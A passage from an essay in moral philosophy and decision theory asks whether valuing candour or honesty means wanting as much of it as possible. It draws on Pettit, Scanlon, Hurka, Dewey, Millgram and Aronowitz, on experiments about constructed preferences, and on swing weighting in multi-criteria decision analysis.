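A reviewer who honours honesty can still hope that her colleagues will tell the truth, and can try to persuade them to. She may even prefer more honesty to less when everything else is equal. Her refusal to lie therefore doesn't refute the maximising reading, because the two outcomes differ in who lies as well as in how many lies there are. But it does cast doubt on the idea that valuing honesty is only a matter of preferring more of it. Many people would say that a woman who would never lie values honesty, even if she doesn't mind how many lies strangers tell each other. Yet neither reading fits her unless "more honesty"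 means only more of her own.

Pettit argues that honouring conflicts with the requirement that moral judgements apply to everyone alike:

1. If the reviewer thinks it is right for her not to lie, she must think it right for anyone in a similar situation.
2. Thinking an act right gives her a reason to prefer that it happen, so she has a reason to prefer that none of these people lie.
3. Sometimes she can best satisfy this preference by lying herself.

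If she still refuses, she seems to give her own conduct a special importance, which the requirement was supposed to rule out. Pettit thinks she can avoid this only by treating "right" like "prudent". The fact that an investment is prudent for you gives you, but nobody else, a reason to prefer that you make it. He considers this a substantial drawback, though perhaps not a decisive one. How serious it is depends on step 2. People who think that a judgement of rightness mainly guides the person acting will not mind it.

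### Scanlon on friendship

Honesty may seem unusually easy to honour because it is a way of behaving, but the philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes a similar argument about friendship, which people can clearly have more or less of. According to *Value and Friendship* (Hurka 2006), Scanlon accepts that people who value friendship have reasons to keep their friends, make new ones and perhaps encourage friendships among others. But he thinks their main reasons are to be loyal, care about their friends' interests, stay in touch and so on. Betraying a friend to make several new ones would not show that someone valued friendship.

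The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* describes friendship as grounded in each friend's concern for the other's welfare, for the other's sake. This helps to explain Scanlon's verdict, because someone who exchanges one friend for two treats that friend as a source of something other people could supply equally well. It is therefore doubtful that he cared about her for her own sake.

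Scanlon argues against what he calls the *teleological* view of value, which holds that only states of affairs have value and that the only appropriate response to value is to promote it. He accepts that this view is plausible for pleasure and pain, but not for everything else that makes a life good.

### Attitudes and reasons

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally that different goods call for different attitudes. It is appropriate to use a tool, admire a painting, respect a stranger and love a child. Wanting there to be more of something is only one possible attitude, and it would be an odd primary attitude towards a child.

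In *Commentary*, Pinsent discusses the philosopher Glen Pettigrove's example of a mother who urges her child to do his best today, because otherwise she will be obliged to love him less. Pettigrove uses the example to criticise the principle, which he finds in the work of Hurka and others, that people's attitudes should be proportional to the value of their objects. Pinsent agrees that the principle has unacceptable results, but points out that many theorists of value have never put all goods on one scale.

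Joseph Raz thinks that reasons depend on value, but he argued against the thesis that people have reason only to promote it. According to Kiesewetter's *Are All Practical Reasons Based on Value?* (2022), Raz holds that the reason for an action is always some good feature of the action itself or of its consequences. A walk with a friend can be worth taking because it is a good way to spend time with her, whether or not it leads to more friendship.

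Raz also argues that whatever justifies an action has to fit the reasons people act on. If only promoting value could justify visiting someone in hospital, a woman who went because the patient was her friend would be justified only if her visit happened to do the most good. Consequentialists can answer, as they could answer Stocker, that people often do more good if they don't think about doing the most good. But then her friendship is only something useful for her to have in mind, whereas Raz thinks it is part of what justifies the visit.

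Kiesewetter thinks that some reasons don't rest on the value of the action. In an example he takes from Dancy, a father promises his children that if they do their homework without fuss, he will tie his right shoelaces before his left on alternate days. Tying them in that order has no value, but he now has a reason to do it. Kiesewetter argues that the goodness of keeping promises can't explain this reason, because the only good feature that all acts of keeping a valid promise share, and that is specific to them, is that they fulfil an obligation. The obligation has to exist before fulfilling it can be good, so this goodness can't create it.

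The same could be true of lying. The reviewer's refusal to lie is evidence about what valuing honesty involves only if she refuses because she values honesty. If she refuses only because she accepts a rule against lying, she could still think that people should promote honesty and that the rule forbids one way of doing so.

### Hurka's reply

Hurka uses this possibility to defend the teleological view against Scanlon. He thinks the view may well be false, but that friendship can't show this. Scanlon allows defenders of the view to say that something is worth more from one person's point of view than from another's. He also allows them to accept rules that don't rest on value, such as a rule against cheating. Hurka uses both allowances to give an account of friendship with three main elements.

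- Friendship consists mainly of attitudes to other goods and evils. A friend wants the other person to have happiness, knowledge and success, helps her get them, and is pleased when she does. Two people who merely find each other funny may not care about each other at all.
- A friend's happiness is worth more, from one's own point of view, than a stranger's. The extra worth comes from a shared history. Two people who had only read about each other in the newspaper would not be friends, even if each cared more about the other than about anyone else.
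- Caring about a good is worth less than the good itself. Similarly, a torturer's pleasure in his victim's pain is bad, but the pain is worse, and anyone who could prevent only one of the two should prevent the pain.

Hurka suggests that an attitude may always be worth a constant fraction of its object, such as a quarter. Suppose that a friend's happiness counts double. The reviewer can betray a friend, who would lose 10 units of happiness, and gain two new friends, who each have 10 units of happiness whether or not she befriends them.

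| Change | Calculation | Value from her point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Her friend loses happiness | 10 × 2 | −20 |
| She no longer cares about that happiness | 20 × ¼ | −5 |
| She cares about two new people's happiness | 2 × 10 × ¼ | +5 |

The new friends' happiness does not count double, because she has no history with them yet. The betrayal has a total value of −20, so someone who only promotes value would reject it. If the new friendships were between other people, their attitudes would count for even less. Hurka thinks each person's attitudes matter more from their own point of view, just as people feel more shame at their own vices than regret at other people's.

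Scanlon may also mean that some ways of treating a friend are wrong even when they benefit her. A defender of the teleological view can agree if they also accept a separate rule against lying and cheating, and hold that breaking this rule is worse with a friend than with a stranger.

On the numbers in the table, however, more than ten new friends would outweigh the betrayal, unless such a rule forbade it. Hurka accepts that existing friends don't have absolute priority, and that it can be reasonable to leave a less satisfactory relationship in the hope of a better one. But leaving a friend is different from betraying her. If no number of new friends could justify betrayal, that is because of the rule, not the value of friendship.

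A critic could also object that Hurka has separated the reasons to care about a friend from the value of friendship. Hurka replies that a true friend who sees you in pain wants to relieve your pain, and that she would be morally self-indulgent if she mainly wanted to act as a friend. He adds that the reasons and the value are still connected, because nobody can value a friendship she has without caring about her friend. This is a good answer, and it fits Raz's view that people can act out of friendship without acting to preserve it.

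Hurka's account partly avoids the problem in Pettigrove's example, too. If a child's happiness matters more to his mother because of their history together, one bad day at school will hardly change how much she should care about his happiness.

Hurka doesn't claim to have shown that people should only promote value. If friendship consists of attitudes to other goods, then what it involves depends on how people should respond to those goods. It will involve only promoting happiness and knowledge in a friend's life, unless people should also respect these goods, in which case it will involve respecting them too. Friendship therefore can't settle whether people should respect value as well as promote it.

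### Duties as goals

The idea that values can be relative to a person suggests a way to restate any duty as a goal. Instead of saying that the reviewer honours honesty, one can say that she promotes something more specific, such as her own honesty. *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit, 2024) describes honouring this way. For example, it says that requiring people to show respect, rather than to promote respect overall, effectively requires each of them to promote their own showing of respect.

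The goal may have to specify a time as well as a person. Suppose that lying today would keep the reviewer out of a situation in which she would tell five lies next year.

| Goal | One lie prevents five by colleagues | One lie prevents five of her own next year |
|---|---|---|
| As few lies as possible | Lie | Lie |
| As few lies by her as possible | Don't lie | Lie |
| No lie by her now | Don't lie | Don't lie |

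Only the third goal matches a strict duty not to lie. *What Would Lewis Do?* finds a tension in the views of the philosopher David Lewis, who rejected consequentialism as everyday ethics but thought that rational people maximise expected value. It is hard to see how such people could reliably obey rules that are not about promoting the right values. Recasting duties as goals could ease this tension, because if the reviewer gives enough weight to not lying now, she can obey the rule and maximise expected value too.

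In *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, Hurley objects that recasting hides the reasons for these duties. If only states of affairs matter, why should the reviewer care more about her own lies than other people's, or more about a lie today than one next year? The ordinary answer is that the colleagues she is talking to are people, and their value gives her a reason not to lie to them. Hurley points out that this is not a reason to minimise lying in general, her own lying, or her lying now.

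He thinks the recast goals seem natural because "bringing about" has two senses. In a weak sense, anyone who does something brings it about that she does it. In a stronger sense, a person brings about a state of affairs when producing it is her reason for acting, as when she gives to famine relief to prevent a famine. If the reviewer tells the truth, then in the weak sense she brings it about that she tells the truth, but it doesn't follow that she told the truth in order to produce that state of affairs.

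Defenders of consequentialism sometimes ask how it could be wrong to do what is best. Hurley replies that this is persuasive if "what is best" means the best thing to do, but much less so if it means whatever has the best outcome. He accepts that a ranking of outcomes might describe or predict the choices of people who keep their duties, but a utility function can do the same without explaining why anyone chose as they did.

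Hurley mainly shifts the burden of proof, and he allows that there may be good arguments for treating all reasons as reasons to promote something. Someone who recasts duties this way could use Hurka's remark about shame to explain why the reviewer's own lies matter more to her than other people's. But the remark doesn't explain why a lie now should matter more than her later lies. She would presumably be just as ashamed of a lie next year, and five lies then should shame her more than one today.

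Recasting her value as "no lie by her now" also does little to help the maximising reading. This value has only two levels, because she either lies or she doesn't, so saying that more of it is better just means that she prefers not lying to lying.

### Knowledge, nature and persons

If Hurley is right, context can affect both how much of a value someone should seek and whether she should promote it, respect it or do both. The reviewer in the original example did both. She could choose any level of candour from 0 to 10 without lying, so she was deciding how much to reveal and never considered lying.

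Knowledge works the same way. On one view that Hurka finds attractive, people have some reason to promote knowledge by sharing useful information, but a stronger reason not to destroy it by lying. A teacher's job is to increase what her pupils know, so the amount matters a great deal in the classroom. A reviewer's promise to keep a paper confidential may remove any reason for her to tell people what is in it, as holists about reasons would expect, but she still shouldn't mislead them about it.

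Honouring a value, in Pettit's sense, means showing it in one's own life. This is harder with nature than with honesty, because a person cannot be a wilderness. Pettit doubts that people can honour every value that consequentialists want to promote. Respecting nature has to mean something else, such as not destroying it.

Suppose a mining company offers to clear one old forest and plant two new ones of the same size. Someone who only wants more forest should accept. Someone who respects the old forest may refuse, but so may someone who thinks an old forest is worth more than two young ones. Refusing to clear one old forest even to save two identical ones would be clearer evidence of respect. On a hillside cleared long ago, there is no forest left to respect, and a person who respects old forests may want as many trees as will grow.

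Valuing persons doesn't seem to mean wanting as many of them as possible. Even Pettit, who defends consequentialism, thinks it more sensible to make people happy than to make more happy people, since existence is plausibly not a good in itself. Philosophers who think that every added happy life makes the world better would disagree. Wanting more people only in some contexts doesn't capture valuing persons either, because someone could want each region to have what they believe is its best population size, yet treat everyone there with contempt.

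Pleasure and pain are the clearest examples of amounts that people should simply raise or lower, and Scanlon accepted the teleological view of them. Someone who gives to famine relief wants fewer people to starve and cares little about who prevents the starvation. Money and other useful things are also amounts of this kind, at least when people want them only for what they can do with them.

Even with pain, it may seem that reducing the total isn't all that matters. If a nurse could spare five patients some pain by inflicting the same amount on a sixth who had not agreed to it, many people would say that she shouldn't. One possible explanation is that she has a stronger reason not to cause pain than to prevent it, in which case pain matters as more than a total to reduce. Another is that she owes the sixth patient respect as a person.

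The second explanation becomes more plausible if only one patient is involved. Hardly anyone would hesitate to accept one painful injection now to avoid five equally painful ones next year, but many would hesitate to tell one lie now to avoid telling five next year.

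## How the right amount is learned from trial and observation

A person who values candour still has to learn how much to want in a given situation. The reviewer's best levels, 4 in the meeting and 9 in the office, came from a formula for benefits and harms. A real reviewer has no such formula, so she has to make remarks, watch what happens and adjust how candid she is.

### Testing values by living them

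In a passage that Lee quotes in *Experiments in Living*, John Stuart Mill calls for "different experiments of living", so that people can test the worth of whole ways of life in the same way, by trying them. He limits this freedom to conduct that doesn't injure others and to matters that mainly concern the person herself. The reviewer's trials hardly meet these conditions, because her colleague suffers most when one goes wrong.

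Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's own life as an example of such an experiment. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's view that only the quantity of pleasure matters. At twenty, Mill realised that achieving every reform he was working for would not make him happy. He became depressed, and reading poetry helped him recover. On Anderson's reading, Bentham's view failed the test because it could neither explain the crisis nor show a way out of it. Mill's later view, which ranked pleasures such as recognising beauty and nobility higher, did better. One recovery is weak evidence, since depression can lift for many reasons. But the example shows that an experiment can test what a person thinks is good, as well as how she tries to get it.

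John Dewey built a theory of ethics on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he distinguished *prizing* a thing, or liking it and tending to go after it, from *appraising* it, or judging whether to prize it. An appraisal is a prediction that acting in a certain way will have consequences you will value. You test it by acting on it. "Level 4 is right for the meeting" is therefore a prediction that the reviewer will be content with what follows from a remark at level 4, including the side effects.

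Dewey judged an action by whether it solves the problem in the situation at hand. He denied that anything has value regardless of context, so he would also have rejected the view that valuing something means maximising it. He thought that people have to decide how much each consideration matters in each new situation. Suppose a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews. He may decide that style matters more this time, because he formed his old priorities when he needed suits for other purposes.

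Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, describes Michelle, who looks after office plants. To save the cost of a replacement, she nursed a nearly leafless tree back to health, and she found the work thrilling. She concluded that she likes reviving living things and that her next job should involve it. Millgram argues that she learned a new goal by something very like induction, reasoning from particular observations to general beliefs. Her pleasure was a direct judgement that the work was desirable, just as you can see that there is milk in the refrigerator without inferring it from your other beliefs. Like eyesight, such judgements can be wrong, and a drug addict's often are.

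Millgram argues that pleasure is accurate when it fades with repetition, because the twentieth cup of milk really is less desirable than the first. He is replying to the objection that pleasure differs from sight in this respect, since seeing the milk repeatedly only makes you more certain that it is there. If he is right, people can learn from pleasure how much of a thing to want as well as which things to want.

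### Three levels in two settings

Suppose the reviewer tries levels 2, 5 and 8 once in each setting and scores how well each remark went. Assume for now that luck plays no part, so her scores match the formula exactly.

| Setting | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 8 | Estimated best level | True best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 15.5 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Private | 16.5 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 8.3 | 9 |
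| Average of both | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 5.5 | |

The estimates come from fitting a parabola, a simple curve with one peak, to each row of unrounded scores. For the public setting, the steps are:

1. Between levels 2 and 5, the score rises by 2.0, or about 0.7 per level. On a parabola, this is the slope at the midpoint, 3.5.
2. Between levels 5 and 8, the score falls by 7.5, or 2.5 per level. This is the slope at 6.5.
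3. The slope of a parabola changes at a steady rate, so it reaches zero about a fifth of the way from 3.5 to 6.5. The peak is therefore near 4.1.

The private estimate is too low because the true curve is not a parabola. It is also less trustworthy because it is slightly above the highest level she tried. Even so, a remark at 8.3 would be only 0.1 points worse than one at 9.

A reviewer who ignored the setting would average the scores and settle on 5.5 everywhere. She would be too blunt in meetings, losing 1.2 points in each, and too mild in private talks, losing 2.2 in each, even though every score she used was correct.

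A single unlucky trial can also make a preference that peaks look as if it keeps rising. Suppose her colleague was tired when she tried level 5 in private, and the remark scored 3 points less than it otherwise would have. The score would then rise by 4.5 between levels 2 and 5 and by 5.8 between levels 5 and 8, so the fitted curve would keep getting steeper. She would conclude that in private, more candour is better all the way up to 10.

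Repeating trials reduces error slowly, since halving the typical error takes four times as many trials. If a single score is typically off by 3 points, two public trials at each of levels 5 and 8 are enough to make the gap between their average scores at least twice its typical error. Separating levels 3 and 4 equally well would take about 200 trials of each, but confusing them loses her only 0.6 points per remark.

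Widely spaced trials teach her more, but they also do more damage. Her three public trials scored 11.1 points less in total than staying at level 4 would have, and 8.1 of those points were lost at level 8. If her scores are accurate and she would otherwise have used level 5.5 in every meeting, the improvement makes up for the trials by the seventh meeting after them. Someone who reviews in public only once a year might reasonably skip the trials. The improvement also benefits only the people she reviews later, not the colleague she humiliated at level 8.

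Dewey thought of deliberation as a thought experiment, which suggests an easier first step than a real trial. If she can already imagine how a remark at level 8 would go, she can leave it out and use her real trials on levels 3 to 6, where she is less sure.

### Noticing that the audience matters

Before the reviewer can score the settings separately, she has to think of separating them. Suppose she doesn't, and keeps a single estimate of how well level 8 works, moving it halfway towards each new score. If she alternates between the office and the meeting, the scores are 26.8, 9.9, 26.8 and so on, and her estimate ends up swinging between about 21 and 16 instead of settling. This is a clue that she has lumped together two kinds of case. At level 2, the scores in the two settings differ by only one point, so a reviewer who was always mild would never get this clue.

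The halfway rule is a simple example of *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for learning from rewards. Aronowitz points out in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a reinforcement learner can assign values only to the situations and actions she distinguishes. Aronowitz calls this set of distinctions the learner's *state space* and argues that it contains part of what the learner values.

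Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks the dietary laws matter, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and not, say, "spicy or mild?", which affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her former life.

One could reply that the question is only a trace of values she used to have. When a designer picks the most useful way for a robot to represent a maze, the robot's distinctions merely reflect its goal, because anybody who knew the goal, the maze and how much computation each representation takes could work them out. Aronowitz argues that people's distinctions can't be derived from their current goals in this way. In an experiment she describes, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were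 more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving figure changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there.

This experiment shows that people's distinctions can come from sources other than their goals, but it doesn't show that those distinctions are values. Noticing a turn doesn't mean that a French speaker cares about turns. Aronowitz's view is more convincing when a distinction repeatedly leads someone to choose or avoid something. She imagines Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds but sorts windows by the number of panes, even though he knows that the coating matters more. If he does this consistently, she would call him ambivalent about birds. Likewise, a reviewer who never considers who else is in the room may care less about her colleague's exposure than she believes.

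Once the reviewer notices that something is wrong with her estimates, she still has to find the feature responsible. If all her public reviews are of senior colleagues and all her private ones are of junior colleagues, she can't separate the effect of the audience from the effect of rank. She needs pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) call such pairs *swaps* and study how many questions about them a program must ask to learn a person's conditional preferences.

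The number of questions needed depends heavily on how many features can affect each preference. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features. If a preference can depend on any number of the others, Alanazi and colleagues' results imply that any method needs at least 425 questions in the worst case. If each preference depends on at most one other feature, the same calculation gives a minimum of 8, though more may be necessary. The reviewer will learn much faster if she is right to assume that few features affect each preference.

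She can also learn faster by guessing. Alanazi and colleagues discuss an earlier method that combines single comparisons with guesses at the whole network. The user accepts each guess or corrects it with a counterexample. The number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which single comparisons alone cannot achieve. The reviewer can do the equivalent by following a rule such as "be milder when there is an audience" until a case goes badly, and then revising it.

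### Learning from other people's cases

By watching others, the reviewer can see the results of remarks she would never risk herself. If a colleague makes a level 8 remark in a meeting and regrets it, she doesn't need to try one. But another person's best level may not be hers. An eminent professor might get away with a remark that would look arrogant from a new lecturer, and Millgram points out that different things are desirable for different people. Some programs that learn from many users treat each person's differences from the group's preferences as noise, which works well only for people who are close to typical.

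Observation can also teach a person what to look for. Aronowitz imagines Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does. Zaid gradually learns to make the distinctions his brother makes. In Aronowitz's view, this gives him a reason to start caring about birds, because it is better to have a coherent set of values, though she isn't sure this is intuitive. The reason seems weak, since Zaid could become just as coherent by dropping the distinctions. But a reviewer who starts watching listeners' faces because her mentor does may discover something that already mattered to her, which is a better reason to care than coherence.

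### What marks a trial as a success

The scores in the table need a basis, because the reviewer can't learn from a remark at level 5 without some standard for judging it better or worse than the remark at level 2. If that standard is the amount of some further value, such as her colleague's progress, she seems to want as much of that value as possible. If his progress is also good only up to a point, she needs another standard to find that point, and so on. This series of standards either never ends or ends with something she maximises.

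The reviewer could reply that she has several targets and maximises none of them. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* starts from the premise that nothing in nature awards animals points, as a video game awards them to a player. An animal only has sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must work out their value itself. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn set-points for abstract goals such as financial stability and moral worth, similar to the one they have for warmth, and try to reduce whichever shortfall is largest. Suppose that after a remark, her colleague's understanding is 2 points below her target and his trust in her is 6 points below. A further remark that only improved his understanding would then have no value, because it would leave the larger shortfall, in trust, unchanged.

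This reply refutes the claim that she maximises understanding or trust. But a critic can still say, as with a single set-point, that she maximises closeness to her targets, because someone with several targets can maximise some combination of closeness to each.

Another reply is that the marks are feelings rather than calculations. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that human values are concepts with positive or negative feelings attached, and that these feelings vary with context. He cites experiments in which rats, which normally dislike very salty water, want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it again. The reviewer may similarly feel that a remark went well without measuring it against a target.

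Millgram thinks a critic who says Michelle is then maximising pleasant feelings confuses a sign with a goal, because she uses her pleasure as evidence about tending trees. Similarly, people who investigate a question usually end up with stronger convictions, but they are looking for the truth. If you only wanted convictions, you could listen to well-groomed, sincere-sounding salesmen all day, although knowing why you believed them would soon make you stop. If Michelle took up the work only for the pleasure, and believed the pleasure was no evidence that the work was worth doing, it would start to feel hollow.

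This argument is persuasive about Michelle's work, but less so about chocolate cake. Millgram has to say that someone who wants the cake for pleasure really wants certain sensations, which they will find desirable when they have them. Millgram admits that this is a little forced. Feelings also need checking, because the reviewer might feel good after a blunt remark because she enjoyed her power over her colleague.

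Dewey replied that people can revise the marks too. He accepted that deliberation always stops somewhere, at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". But a person can later appraise what she now takes for granted, perhaps because of how a trial turned out. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch that she could cross only on a narrow log. Her balance is poor, so she decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. Similarly, the reviewer may start by counting a remark as a success if her colleague accepts the criticism. If he accepts everything and then repeats the mistake, she can instead judge her remarks by whether he fixes it.

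This doesn't give her a mark that is beyond doubt, but she doesn't need one. A scientist can discover that one instrument is faulty by using another that is itself fallible. Without a certain mark, though, she can't test all her marks at once. If they are all biased in the same direction, for instance because she always overlooks quiet people, her trials may never reveal it.

The critic can still insist that some value lies behind all these revisions and that the reviewer always wants more of it. In Millgram's example, somebody sets out to buy a blender but decides on a food processor instead, so the critic says that he really wanted a kitchen appliance. Then he buys expensive spices, and the critic has to say that he wanted excitement in the kitchen. The supposed goal becomes vaguer with each change of mind, until it is something like happiness, which can't guide anyone who hasn't decided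 what happiness consists of. If the reviewer's goal is whatever makes things go well, it is as empty as "maximise honesty", and it doesn't commit her to always wanting more candour.

### Are preferences found or made?

So far, the reviewer has used trials to find a best level that already existed. The economist Charles Plott proposed a similar view of preferences in general, the *discovered preference hypothesis*, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He argued that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. Their first choices in an unfamiliar task can be impulsive and erratic, and later ones are better evidence of what they want.

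*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes six experiments that cast doubt on this. In the best known, 55 business students looked at products such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, students with the highest fifth of numbers offered $56 on average, and those with the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines.

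Such valuations are *coherent* because they vary sensibly with differences between products, but *arbitrary* because an irrelevant number influences their overall level. Ariely and colleagues found the same pattern when they paid people to listen to unpleasant sounds, and concluded that experience with a good does not reduce the effect. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, they argue that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after trying it.

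Later work suggests that these effects are less reliable than they first appeared. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the original experiment with sounds and found a smaller effect. Prices may also be a special case, since a student can know how much she likes a keyboard without knowing how to put that in dollars. Ariely and colleagues reply that the effect isn't limited to cash prices.

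Even a modest effect of this kind would matter for the reviewer. Suppose one reviewer's first boss treated level 3 as normal in meetings, another's treated level 6 as normal, and each reviewer is now three levels blunter in private. Both adjust to their audience in the same way, but at least one of them has the wrong level in public. So adjusting consistently to context is poor evidence that somebody has learned the right amount. Unlike the students, the reviewer can check whether her colleague corrected the flaw, and the answer doesn't depend on her first boss.

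*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) reports that most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to something. The MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable before a person's first decision and largely fixed after it. If that is right, early trials matter most, and a reviewer should try several levels before she gets used to any of them.

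### Trials that change the judge

A long trial can also change the person who has to evaluate it. Suppose the reviewer is very blunt in public for a year, gets used to people's distress, and comes to give it half as much weight as before. A remark at level 8 in the meeting now scores 21.9 instead of 9.9, and her best level rises from 4 to about 6.3, though her colleagues suffer just as much as they used to. The year may have cured her of squeamishness or made her callous, and she can't tell which from her new scores.

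The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses more dramatic changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014), with having a child as her main example. She argues that people can't know beforehand what having a child will be like for them, and that it may also change what they care about most, so they can't choose by comparing how much they would value each outcome. Asking parents is of limited help, because parents judge by the preferences that parenthood gave them.

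In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class although she doesn't yet enjoy classical music. The student has only a dim idea of its value and hopes to understand it better by the end. Callard thinks the student can still be rational, as long as she recognises that her present reasons are incomplete. If so, the student should give her later judgement more weight than her first one, because the purpose of the class was to improve her judgement.

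The blunt reviewer didn't set out to care less about distress, so Callard's account gives her no reason to trust her later scores. She could instead use Dewey's test, which is to ask, before endorsing a desire, whether we or an impartial observer could approve of a person who had it. She might well approve of someone who had learned to stay calm when criticising people, but not of someone who had stopped noticing their distress. The test won't settle every case, since a year of bluntness may also have changed what she approves of, but she could ask colleagues who haven't spent a year being blunt.

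### Values as guides to attention

In Joe Edelman's account of values, people learn from trials mainly what to pay attention to. For example, you usually daydream when you cycle, but one day you notice how the wind feels on your skin and decide that this is a better way to ride. Or you are honest with a friend to get something off your chest, and find that the friendship improves. After a while, you are no longer honest for any particular purpose, because that is how you want to be with your friends.

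Edelman distinguishes such values from goals, the outcomes a person wants, and from plans, the actions she intends to take. Someone who values honesty with friends notices when a conversation calls for it and responds. On this account, a value applies to a context from the start. In her colleague's office, the reviewer might value watching for signs that he has misunderstood the flaw, and in the meeting, for the point at which he stops listening. She would then be blunter in the office without ever choosing a number for how blunt to be.

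This fits the contextual reading better than the maximising one, but it leaves open how much is the right amount. A cyclist can pay so much attention to the wind that she misses a car, and a reviewer can watch her colleague's face so closely that she loses her thread. Edelman's account is also better at describing how people use a value than at explaining how they can tell that one value improves on another.

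In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman tried to answer that second question with a study of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed participants about how an AI system should respond to three divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and helped them describe the values behind their answers. Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another in the same context, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to those that participants considered wiser in that context.

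About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. The values of women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highly, although the researchers had not designated anyone an expert. This suggests that people can recognise what others have learned from experiences they haven't had themselves. But participants judged stories rather than trying to live by the values, so a value could rank highly because it sounded wise. In 2025, the three researchers and a larger group extended the approach to institutions as well as AI systems in *Full-Stack Alignment*.

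## Why a preference learned in one range may fail outside it

The reviewer learns most about the levels she has tried. Suppose she is new to public meetings and has made three remarks in them, at candour levels 1, 2 and 3, which scored 11.6, 15.5 and 17.4. She could fairly sum up her experience as "in meetings, more candour is better". But by the formula that gave her a best level of 4, a remark at level 10 would score only 0.4, far less than even her mildest remark did.

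Her summary expresses a *local* preference, one about small changes from her current level. The maximising reading is correct only if she has a *global* preference, which holds over the whole scale. People's evidence about their preferences is mostly local, because they seldom move far from their usual level of anything.

The three scores fit both readings, as two simple curves illustrate. A parabola passes through all three scores. A logarithmic curve, which rises forever but more and more slowly, matches the first two exactly and misses the third by 0.3.

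| Candour in the meeting | Formula | Parabola | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | −22.4 | 24.4 |

A reviewer who believed the logarithmic curve would choose level 10, while one who believed the parabola would choose about 3.5 and expect level 10 to be bad. Both would be wrong about level 10 by more than 20 points. Her gains shrank from 3.8 points to 1.9, which is consistent with a later peak, a plateau, or a curve that never stops rising.

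### What a rating of importance leaves out

Even if candour is one of the things she cares about most, it may not follow that she should want a great deal of it. Decision analysts, who help people choose between complicated options, have a good reason to distrust that inference. They often score each option on several attributes, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. The weights make sense as measures of importance only together with a range of levels for each attribute.

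*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. An Accord costs $16,100, a Saturn $16,000 and a Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best of the three on everything except price. On a *local scale*, the best car on offer for each attribute scores 10 and the worst scores 0, so the Cavalier gets 10 for price and the Accord 0, although they are only $200 apart. The totals are 7.0 for the Cavalier, 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord (Monat prints 0.3, but the scores add up to 3.0). The buyer therefore chooses the Cavalier and saves about 1%, although it is the worst of the three on everything except price.

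The buyer chose 0.7 while thinking about car prices in general, but the analyst applied it to a difference of $200. If she had a range of $8,000 in mind, $200 is a fortieth of that, so the weight on price has to shrink in proportion. After the analyst adjusts all four weights and rescales them to add up to 1, price gets about 0.18 and the Accord wins easily. This is why decision analysts such as Ralph Keeney, co-author with Howard Raiffa of a standard 1976 textbook on these methods, hold that "how important is price?" has no definite answer until somebody states the range.

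*Swing weighting* builds the range into the question:

1. Imagine an option with the worst available level of every attribute.
2. Pick the attribute that you would most like to raise from its worst level to its best, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Rate the swing in each other attribute against it.

In the meeting, raising candour from 1 to 4 adds 6.4 points of value for the reviewer, while raising it from 4 to 10 subtracts 17.6, so no single weight fits both changes. She could sincerely rate candour as very important because getting the level right matters so much to her, which is a reason to avoid 10 as well as 1.

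Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. They used an index that equals 1 if people adjust as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't adjust at all. Monat reports that the results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for their weights. Monat reports that the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people had to trade one attribute off against another. Even an index of 0.62 would be too low to correct the car buyer's choice, because price would keep a weight of about 0.51 and the Cavalier would still beat the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94.

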